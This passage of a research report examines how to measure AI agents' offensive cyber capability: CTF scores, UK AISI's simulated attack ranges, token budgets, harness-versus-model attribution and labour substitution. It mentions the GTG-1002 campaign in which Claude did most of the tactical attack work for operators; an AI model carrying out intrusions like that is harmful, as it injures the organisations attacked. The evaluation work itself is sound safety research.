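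An organiser could get a causal estimate of AI's effect by recruiting teams willing to work with or without an agent and randomly choosing which ones get one. The organiser could also let every team use AI on a random half of the challenges. Either design would add little to the cost of running the contest, though it would be hard to stop teams from using AI when it wasn't allowed.

### What a CTF score can establish

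Failure on CTF challenges can be informative because the challenges remove so many of the difficulties of a real attack. An agent that can't exploit a planted weakness with nobody watching is unlikely to exploit a similar one in a guarded network. Failure is especially informative at a stage that every route to the goal must go through, because an agent that never passes that stage can't complete the attack, however high its other scores are.

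A failure is evidence that an agent lacks an ability only if the tester gave it a fair chance. Milner and colleagues gave six models $3 per attempt, and the models found the flag in a median of 36 percent of Cybench attempts. Months earlier, Mythos Preview had completed every task. The models were different, but a tester who saw only the lower figure might have ruled out abilities that another model already had. OpenAI treats its own evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, more time or different software around the model could produce a higher score. Evidence that agents lack an ability also goes out of date quickly, as RAND found when it retested its own challenges with newer agents.

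Meserole defends benchmarks as standardised, repeatable tasks that let researchers compare models and follow trends. Such comparisons are sound as long as the testers keep the tools and budget the same and the benchmark isn't saturated. A rise from 20 to 60 percent on an unchanged set of private challenges is good evidence that a model has improved at those challenges, even if nobody knows how the score relates to real attacks.

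CTF-style tests can also show where agents get stuck if the grader records more than the final flag. ExploitBench divides the work on each flaw into 16 automatically graded steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could routinely reach the code and crash the program, but only GPT-5.5 took control of it, and on just one flaw. Mythos Preview took full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. The graded steps showed that the bottleneck was turning a crash into control, which would not have been clear from a test that recorded only crashes or only full control. By September, Astra was taking full control in all 41 tasks, though in at least one it used a different flaw from the one it had been given.

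## Testing a whole attack in a simulated network

A cyber range joins up the stages that capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges test one at a time. The agent starts on one machine in a simulated network and has to reach a goal elsewhere, and whatever it finds, misses or breaks along the way affects the later stages. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving most of its effort from custom CTF challenges to ranges. A typical CTF target was at most a handful of small machines that could all reach one another, so an agent could map everything with a quick scan. In a company's network, firewalls separate groups of machines that run different operating systems. An agent there has to explore, back out of dead ends, and notice when something it learned in one place is useful in another.

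Ghanem called much of this work "incredibly boring", which is one reason contest organisers leave it out. But keeping track of dull details over many hours is a large part of orchestration, and Ghanem thought it probably contained the bottlenecks most worth measuring. In a range, testers can also record how far an agent gets. They can check for a real effect, such as a change in how industrial equipment behaves, as well as for a hidden string.

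Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest how much harder a whole attack is than isolated tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model could reliably solve all six of AISI's longest isolated tasks, each of which would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. Yet it finished AISI's main range in only 3 of 10 attempts. The range is also longer than any of the six tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

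### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. A shorter range, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery. AISI's experts built weaknesses into both networks and arranged them in a sequence. Both exercises begin after the attacker has gained access to the network.

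AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed without human help. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. The models did much worse on Cooling Tower, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and no run got past the third.

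Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 percent. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI did not see scores level off. Opus 4.6 probably gained the most, since AISI later reported that it averaged 16 steps at the higher budget, about six more than at the lower one. If that trend continued beyond the tested range, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps.

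As AISI points out, an operator needs no technical skill to give an agent a bigger token budget. Opus 4.6 gets less than a third of the way through the attack with 10 million tokens and halfway with 100 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would underestimate what it could do for a criminal willing to pay for more.

More recent data show that scores don't always keep rising with the token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined five models on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that budget, but the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had almost stopped. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps and had less left to gain. They recommend that evaluators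 publish the whole curve of results against budget. A curve that stays flat near the bottom is much better evidence that a model can't do something than one low score, although the model might still score higher with different software around it.

AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human. The seven-model study puts it at 14 hours for an expert, and the best run covered about six of those hours. The later evaluation of Mythos Preview puts it at 20 hours, so a completed run represents about 40 percent more expert work under that estimate.

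### The first complete attacks

A model first completed the whole attack in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, matching the best single run in the earlier study, with a tenth of the budget that the trend for Opus 4.6 would imply for that average.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete Cooling Tower. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 on The Last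 Ones, which AISI later reported as 3.

Ten attempts are few enough that luck can strongly affect the result. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 completions could still appear about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer version was better.

### Average steps and full completions

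AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that complete every step, and these two measures can rank systems differently. The table shows a made-up example in which two systems each make ten attempts at a 32-step range.

| System | What happens in ten attempts | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops after step 24 every time | 24 | 0 |
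| B | Finishes five times, stops after step 8 five times | 20 | 5 |

System A completes more steps on average, but System B finishes the whole attack more often. An attacker working alone who can start again after a failure would want System B, because it has a 97 percent chance of finishing at least once in five independent attempts. A skilled operator might prefer System A if she can get it past whatever stops it at step 24, because it reliably does three-quarters of the work before she has to step in.

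Published results contain a similar case. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 averaged about 17 steps and did finish it. The test conditions may have differed, but the one-step difference in averages doesn't show that only one of the models took over the network.

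An average can also hide how a model improved. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in its first ten attempts, 96 of them in the three runs that finished the whole attack. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the improvement came from the three completed runs. One possible explanation is that a few hard steps near the middle stopped most runs, and a model that got past them could usually do the rest. The share of attempts that reached each step would show whether this is right.

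The steps also differ in how much work they take. TechInformed notes that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, and AISI's estimates suggest they take experts longer. The best run in the seven-model study completed 69 percent of the steps, but those steps account for only about 43 percent of the estimated 14 hours of expert work. On average, an expert would spend about 16 minutes on each step the run completed and 48 minutes on each of the ten that remained. The run's score would therefore be much lower if steps were weighted by expert time.

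Counting completed attacks is the better measure when the attacker gains nothing until the end, but it can't distinguish between systems that all fail. In February 2026, all seven models in AISI's study would have scored zero on this measure, which would have hidden the rise from 1.7 steps to 9.8. A partial attack can also do serious damage. For example, a thief who has copied the customer records by step 20 may not need to take over the rest of the network.

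### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was becoming too easy to reveal differences between the best models, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

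Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, and usage cost hundreds of dollars at most. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, but even that would be far above Mythos Preview's first result on a much easier network.

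Some of the test conditions made the attack easier. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Zorz lists other caveats from AISI's technical report. A network configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which removed part of the intended attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

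Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The network had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems found in large organisations. AISI also noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each improve the results. These conditions don't exactly offset those that may have made the attack easier, and the test covered only one small network with no cloud services.

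"Hardened" has no standard meaning either. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", yet the model beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because the two organisations used different targets and AISI's had an unintended weakness. Evaluators who call a network hardened should list its defences and say which were working during the test.

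### Separating orchestration from discovery

The success on Zero Energy is hard to interpret as evidence about orchestration, because the models did more than combine public tools. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A success could therefore depend on discovering something new, fitting it into a long operation, or both.

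In the simplest case, a model's chance of finishing is its chance of making the necessary discovery multiplied by its chance of then completing the operation. A model with a 20 percent chance of discovery and a 90 percent chance of completion would finish 18 percent of the time, and so would a model with those figures reversed. The two would score the same on the range, but only the first would be a capable orchestrator. If someone else published the missing discovery, the first model's success rate would rise to 90 percent, while the second's would rise only to 20 percent.

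GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is ambiguous for the same reason. In other tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol both at exploiting recent browser flaws and at completing Irregular's long scenarios, so Sol could have lacked either ability on Zero Energy. AISI could find out by giving Sol Astra's research results and rerunning the test. If Sol then took over the network, discovery had been the obstacle. If it still failed, the problem would more likely be carrying out or coordinating the operation.

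Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, used hints in a similar way. Their benchmark includes eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, and testers can give an agent only a starting point, add a map of the network, or also name known flaws. GPT-5.5, the best system tested, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks in these networks with the least information and 46.3 percent with more concrete hints. Finding a way through the network was clearly part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed more than half of the tasks with hints. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate that difficulty, because a map also provides some of the planning that belongs to orchestration.

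Ranges with planted, known weaknesses, such as The Last Ones, isolate orchestration better because an agent can finish them without discovering anything new. They still test knowledge, especially in the later steps. Amazon's cyber threshold requires new vulnerabilities, so an evaluator applying it would learn little from a completion of The Last Ones but might learn a lot from Zero Energy. Automation alone can meet OpenAI's High threshold, but one version of that threshold requires "reasonably hardened targets", and AISI describes The Last Ones as weakly defended. The most useful addition for measuring orchestration would be a well-defended network that an attacker can still break into using only published flaws and public tools.

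### Defenders who never respond

The most important thing missing from all three AISI ranges is a person or system that notices the intrusion and acts to stop it. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. After the first Mythos Preview tests, AISI said it would work on ranges with monitoring, protective software and real-time incident response. Zero Energy included automated protection on its machines, but nobody watched the alerts, and no human or AI defender could remove the agent.

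This matters for comparing models as well as for predicting real attacks. The two Astra models have the same completion rate on Zero Energy, but one typically takes almost three times as long. If a defender had a constant chance per hour of finding and removing the intruder, and took 24 hours on average to do so, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape about 53 percent of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 17 percent of the time. A real defender's chance would also depend on how much noise the agent made, so the slower model could do better if it were quieter.

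There is some direct evidence that agents are noisy. Several of Liu and colleagues' networks contained protective software or honeypots, which are decoy machines that alert a defender when somebody touches them. The agents sometimes got past the protective software, but they also triggered decoys and left warning signs. These results show that testers can measure how well an agent hides without waiting for a real attack, but they don't show how well Astra would hide, because the models tested were older.

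If a range had a live defender, the result would depend on the defender's skill. Testers could instead record every alert in an undefended range and calculate afterwards when a defender of a given speed would have intervened. That would take little extra work, but it would not show how an agent recovers after losing access to a machine, which is an important part of orchestration. Repeating the attack against the same automated defender would test recovery and still allow a fair comparison between models.

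Ranges leave out other parts of an operation too. AISI's exercises start with access to the network, so they don't test how an attacker chooses a victim or gets in. Each has a single target and therefore can't show whether one operator could supervise thirty attacks at once. Their networks are also small, which gives an agent fewer irrelevant machines and files to search than in a large company.

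### Why a range result isn't yet uplift

Like a CTF score, a range result measures ability, not uplift, unless testers add a comparison condition. AISI's estimates that an expert would need 14 and 20 hours don't supply one, because they don't give the proportion of experts who would finish or what a beginner could do with ordinary tools. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is between older and newer AI models, so it measures progress in AI. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

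Conventional automation would be the easiest comparison to add, but it needs care in a range with a planted route. A programmer who knows the route through The Last Ones could write a script that follows it every time, which would make the agent appear to add nothing. A fair comparison needs a script written by someone who has never seen the network. Testers could give that programmer and the agent the same tools and starting access, then run the script and the agent on several networks that neither the programmer nor the agent has encountered. Comparing the agent with a script that handles only the predictable steps would show how much of the agent's score depends on adapting to what it finds.

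To measure the uplift to people, researchers could use the design of the RAND trial but give the AI group agents that can act inside the range. On Zero Energy, the agents already succeed almost every time on their own, so the uplift would depend almost entirely on how often people with public tools could succeed from the same starting point. It would be close to 100 percentage points for a novice who would never succeed with those tools, but at most 10 points for a specialist team that succeeds nine times in ten, even if the agent finished in a day and the team needed three weeks.

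## Separating the model from its harness and its user

Evaluators usually report a test result under a model's name, but a successful operation also depends on a harness, public tools and a person. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, but it could have done very little without the harness, the tools and the operators. This makes it hard to determine how much of the result came from the model, and removing the parts one at a time doesn't solve the problem.

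### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Suppose an attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time using a certain model and harness together, and never succeeds with only one of them. Removing either one lowers the success rate by 60 points, so each seems to contribute 60 points. Those contributions add up to 120 points, twice the actual gain. Adding the parts one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because whichever part is added first seems to contribute nothing and the second seems to contribute all 60 points.

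Removing one part at a time can also understate what each part contributes. If a better model and a better harness can each raise an attacker's success rate from 0 to 60 percent, and the two together also reach 60 percent, removing either one leaves the rate unchanged. Each then appears to contribute nothing, although removing both would lower the rate by 60 percentage points.

Cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group can share what they achieve together, has a standard solution called the Shapley value. It dates from 1953, according to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025). As *AgentSHAP* (2025) explains, it averages what a part adds over every order in which someone could add the parts. For a model M and a harness H, the model's share is

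½ × [*v*(M) − *v*(0)] + ½ × [*v*(M, H) − *v*(H)],

where *v*(M, H) is the success rate with both, *v*(M) and *v*(H) are the rates with one, and *v*(0) is the rate with neither. In both examples, the model and the harness get 30 points each. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names four properties that only this method has. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together.

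Real results show how much the order can matter. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, under the university's rules for security testing. It scored the weaknesses each agent found by technical difficulty and seriousness. Four of the scores almost form a grid.

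| Models | In CyAgent, an existing harness | In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (in ARTEMIS, with several other models supervising it) | 23.6 | 95.2 |

The highest score is 75.8 points above the lowest. Changing the models first adds 4.2 points, and the new harness then adds 71.6. In the other order, the harness adds 33.8 and the models add 42.0. The models account for about 6 percent of the gain or 55 percent, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, attributes 23.1 points to the models and 52.7 to the harness. These shares are only illustrative, because the second row doesn't use the same models in both columns and each score comes from a single run. CyAgent also stopped after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted.

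Order matters much less when the parts work independently. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports 70 attempts with each of four versions of an automated security-testing system. Without either of two harness components, 38 attempts succeeded. Adding only the first raised this to 46, adding only the second raised it to 50, and adding both raised it to 59. If their effects added up, the total would be 58, so almost any method would divide the credit the same way.

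Calculating the Shapley value requires a result for every combination of parts. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) can get these results by automatically swapping an agent's components in and out. A model, a harness, a set of tools and a person make 16 combinations, and half of them require recruiting people. Like any uplift figure, each part's share also depends on what replaces a missing part.

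Shapley values depend on how finely an evaluator divides the system. If a model and a harness are both necessary, each gets half the credit. If the evaluator counts the harness as two necessary components, each of the three parts gets a third, so the harness's total rises from a half to two-thirds although the system hasn't changed. The Shapley value divides credit consistently, but it can't show which division a decision requires.

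### What changed in RAND's retest

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of the challenges from RAND's trial of simulated attacks. Participants in that trial had almost never finished the harder challenges. The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it solved each one in under an hour. Model charges for the whole set were less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to work around hung processes.

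At least three things had changed since the trial. The models were newer than those Aguirre and colleagues had tested, they worked as agents instead of chatbots, and their operators were RAND's researchers instead of recruited participants.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise can now solve all these challenges if they can install Claude Code. That is plausible, given how little the prompts contained, but the retest didn't show it, because it didn't give Claude Code to novices. The researchers presumably knew what a correct solution looked like and could tell when a process had hung, while a novice might have kept waiting for it.

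The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The second model's time and cost then partly reflect the first model's work. To get separate results, a tester has to restore the target between attempts.

The retest is good evidence that abilities which were out of most participants' reach in 2025 had become cheap and widely available by April 2026, but it can't show why. Perhaps novices using Opus 4.6 in a chat window would also have finished the harder challenges, in which case the newer model explains most of the change. Or perhaps the trial's own models could have finished them as agents, and the chat format had limited what they could do. RAND has tested two of the eight possible combinations of two model generations, two ways of using them and two kinds of operator.

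Other studies suggest both explanations are partly right. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5, one of the models in the original trial, as an agent in ARTEMIS, and it outscored five of the ten security professionals they had hired to test the same network. A model from 2025 could therefore do a lot more as an agent than the trial's results suggest.

Newer models also appear to have made a difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested models on a practice network of 15 machines with 27 flags, using three ways of organising the agents. Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags under all three, while the previous version, Opus 4.5, never captured more than 6. However, faults ended eight of the ten Opus 4.5 runs early, so the gap may exaggerate the difference between the models.

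Claude Code's particular design probably mattered less than its ability to let the model act. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared it with a very simple harness in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR estimated the length of software task that Opus 4.5 could complete in each, then recalculated the estimates many times from randomly redrawn data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 percent of these recalculations, so neither harness was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5 percent. Both comparisons were between agents, so they don't show how much a model gains by moving from a chat window to an agent.

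RAND could test one missing combination without recruiting anyone by running the trial's original models as agents on the same challenges. Giving novices a current agent would cost more, but it would test the conclusion Sperisen and colleagues drew about novices.

### Comparisons that change one part

Researchers have published many comparisons that hold either the model or the harness fixed, mostly on programming and office work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published programming scores, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small customer-service test. The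 table gives the gaps they found, in points out of 100.

| Source | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Yao and colleagues | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | 10.9 to 45.6 |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 20.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.2 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 |
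| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | Up to 26.7 | 6.7 in one harness |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and designed harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, so the harness was likely to matter more. They report that harnesses caused 7.8 times as much variance as models, but variance squares the differences, which makes the ratio look larger. In points, the typical difference between harnesses was about 2.8 times the difference between models. Yao and colleagues tested a much wider range of models. In every harness, the gap between the best and worst models was larger than the difference the harness made for nine of the ten models.

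The largest harness effect in the customer-service test, 26.7 points, is weak evidence because each combination had only 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to a difference of four tasks.

Stronger models seem to depend less on their harness. Yao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much its scores varied across harnesses. Published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent across harnesses, while those for the much newer Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. If this pattern holds for hacking, the harness will matter most for weaker models, including many of the free ones that a criminal can run privately. But part of the pattern may arise because scores near the top of a test have less room to vary.

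A harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. ARTEMIS greatly raised GPT-5's score on the live network, but on Cybench's isolated challenges GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) held GPT-5.2 fixed and found that better tools raised its score on separate challenges from 54 to 68 but didn't help it take over more machines in a connected network. Adding a planning component let it take over three machines instead of two. One extra machine is weak evidence, but both studies suggest that isolated challenges can't measure a harness's contribution to orchestration.

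A harness can also affect the number of tokens used per success more than the chance of success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming benchmark, attributes 32 percent of the variation in results to the task, 2.7 percent to the model and 0.3 percent to the harness. But the open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. An attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about twice as much with the first harness.

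No harness is best for every model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and harness and found that both the ranking of models and the best harness for each model changed with the task. The comparison doesn't isolate the causes of these differences, because the combinations also differed in settings, tools and budgets. In hacking contests with live opponents, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching the model and harness well changed results by a factor of up to 2.6, though they develop one of the harnesses they tested.

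Many published hacking comparisons change the model and the harness at once. On simulated company networks, Liu and colleagues ran three models in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 completed 15.0 percent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12.2 percent and GLM-5.1 11.4 percent. GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many as Opus 4.7, but it ran in Codex, so an unknown part of its lead may come from the harness. Yao and colleagues ran ten models from several developers in both Claude Code and Codex. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) therefore overstates the difficulty when it maintains that each of these harnesses is too closely tied to one company's models for anyone to separate the two effects.

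### The whole system or the model's contribution

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 models, without any supporting software, on finding software flaws and breaking into a defended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. But when the firm put "Claude Sonnet" in an attack harness, it "rivaled" Mythos. The firm concludes that "the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full AI system".

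The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* takes the model to be Sonnet 5 and says the harness closed a gap of 67 points. Booz Allen's figures don't establish that. Its index averages a score for finding flaws (0 for Sonnet 5, 74 for Mythos) and a score for progress through an intrusion (27 and 86). If the harness helped only with the intrusion, Sonnet could have matched Mythos there and still trailed by 37 points on the index. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, and no result for Mythos in the same harness, which would show whether the better model still had an advantage. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen launched a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index.

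The competing view is that a developer should answer only for what its model adds. Otherwise, a company could be blamed for an attack that someone else's harness would have carried out equally well with a free model. Zhang and colleagues accept that people use a model and a harness together, but argue that a score that mixes the two can't be used to rank models.

Current tests rank combinations of model and harness much more reliably than they rank models alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 30,000 test runs to estimate how well rankings would hold up under different conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of combinations were rated between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark, and rankings of models between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model figures by no more than about 0.10, because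 most benchmarks had used only two or three harnesses. Benchmark scores were less reliable than the rankings, which is a problem for any threshold set at a fixed score.

Whole systems are the right unit to measure for a government planning its defences, because a hospital facing an agent that can break in gains nothing from knowing how much of that ability comes from the model. They are also the right unit when a company sells a model and a harness together, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, because the company is responsible for both.

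To decide whether to release a new model, a developer needs to know how much the model adds to a baseline that includes the best public harnesses and is updated as they improve. This is the model's contribution when it is added last, which may be much larger or smaller than its Shapley average. Testers can estimate this contribution by replacing an older model with the new one in several harnesses and reporting every result. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol led GLM-5.3 by 5.7 points in one harness and by 0.7 in another, so a developer that tested in only one harness could greatly overstate or understate the difference.

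A model's contribution can be measured while the model is running in a harness. Sonnet 5 scored 13 without one, but few attackers would choose to work that way, since many harnesses are free. A developer could use such a score to clear its model as harmless, and the harness's maker could say just as truthfully that its software does nothing without a model.

Neither argument would be a good defence after an attack, because shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 percent. If a vault needs two keys and two employees each give one to a thief, neither can claim to have caused only half the theft. The test in California's SB 53 is likewise whether a model "materially contributed" to the harm, and several contributors can meet it at once.

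For open-weight models, the developer also has to allow for harnesses that don't exist yet. It can't restrict access if a later test with a better harness gives an alarming result, so it needs a wider safety margin before release.

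## Counting the labour and cost that AI replaces

An evaluator can often measure how much skilled work a whole system saves without dividing the credit between the model and its harness. Labour substitution is AI doing work that skilled people would otherwise have to do. If skilled people are scarce, doing their work cheaply adds capability even when it adds no knowledge. For example, a criminal group might have only two members who can break into company networks, and each intrusion might take one of them two weeks. The group could then attack only about 50 companies a year, however many public tools it downloaded. An agent that did nine-tenths of the work with the same tools would let the same two people attack about 500.

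Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* argues that the main danger from frontier AI in hacking is "cost collapse", a steep fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare skills. The framework distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Cheaper labour can produce both, because newcomers can afford attacks they previously couldn't and established groups can run more.

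Evaluators measure the saving in several units. Expert hours replaced is the time a skilled person would have needed for the work the AI did. Cost per success is total spending, including spending on failures, divided by the number of successes. Operations per person is the number of attacks one operator can run at once. In the GTG-1002 campaign, two to ten minutes of human review could cover one to four hours of Claude's work. If reviewing were the operator's only job, one person could run 6 to 120 such sessions at once, depending on how long each session and its review took.

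### How long a task an agent can finish

The fourth unit, the time horizon, is how long a task takes people when a system can complete it at a given success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time people on a set of tasks, run an agent on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months.

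An agent that fails half the time is no use for many jobs. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's horizon at 80 percent reliability is only about a quarter as long as at 50 percent. A simple model gives a similar ratio. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5^(*t*/*T*),

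where *T* is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is then 0.32 × *T*. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks would complete 64 percent of two-hour ones.

The measured time horizon also depends on which humans AI is compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) put the 50 percent horizon for hacking at about one hour in March 2025, based on the time a median contest participant took. Professionals might have finished the same challenges much faster, which would have made the horizon shorter.

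AISI measures horizons at the 80 percent level, with cyber experts as its reference. It timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under a threefold increase a year.

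If every task took an expert half as long as AISI thinks, all the horizons would halve but the doubling time would stay the same, so forecasts would shift only slightly. METR gives an example for software tasks, starting from a 2024 model with a horizon of 39 minutes. On the trend at the time, AI would reach month-long tasks in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds only 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time adds 4.8.

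AISI's tasks are too short to find the limits of the newest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in every attempt, even with the token limit, and none of them takes an expert more than 12 hours. AISI therefore can't say how long a task would have to be before the model became unreliable. Without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon, so AISI keeps it. As a result, its published horizons understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

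According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes an expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A 40-hour week of expert work therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a single hour, or about 25 times as many per hour replaced. At $0.85 per million tokens, which is what AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6 in its simulated networks, the cost of replacing an hour of expert work would rise from about $1 to about $20. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they suggest that the price advantage of agents is smallest on long operations, where orchestration matters most.

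### Where an attack costs money

DeepMind's framework identifies bottlenecks by their cost. It borrows from the way statisticians measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. After analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, the researchers assembled a "basket" of seven common attack types. In principle, a tester would record how much AI reduces the time, skill and effort each stage of an attack takes, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. The tester would then combine these measurements into a score for the model.

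To find the costly stages, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the days of work and the direct expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total.

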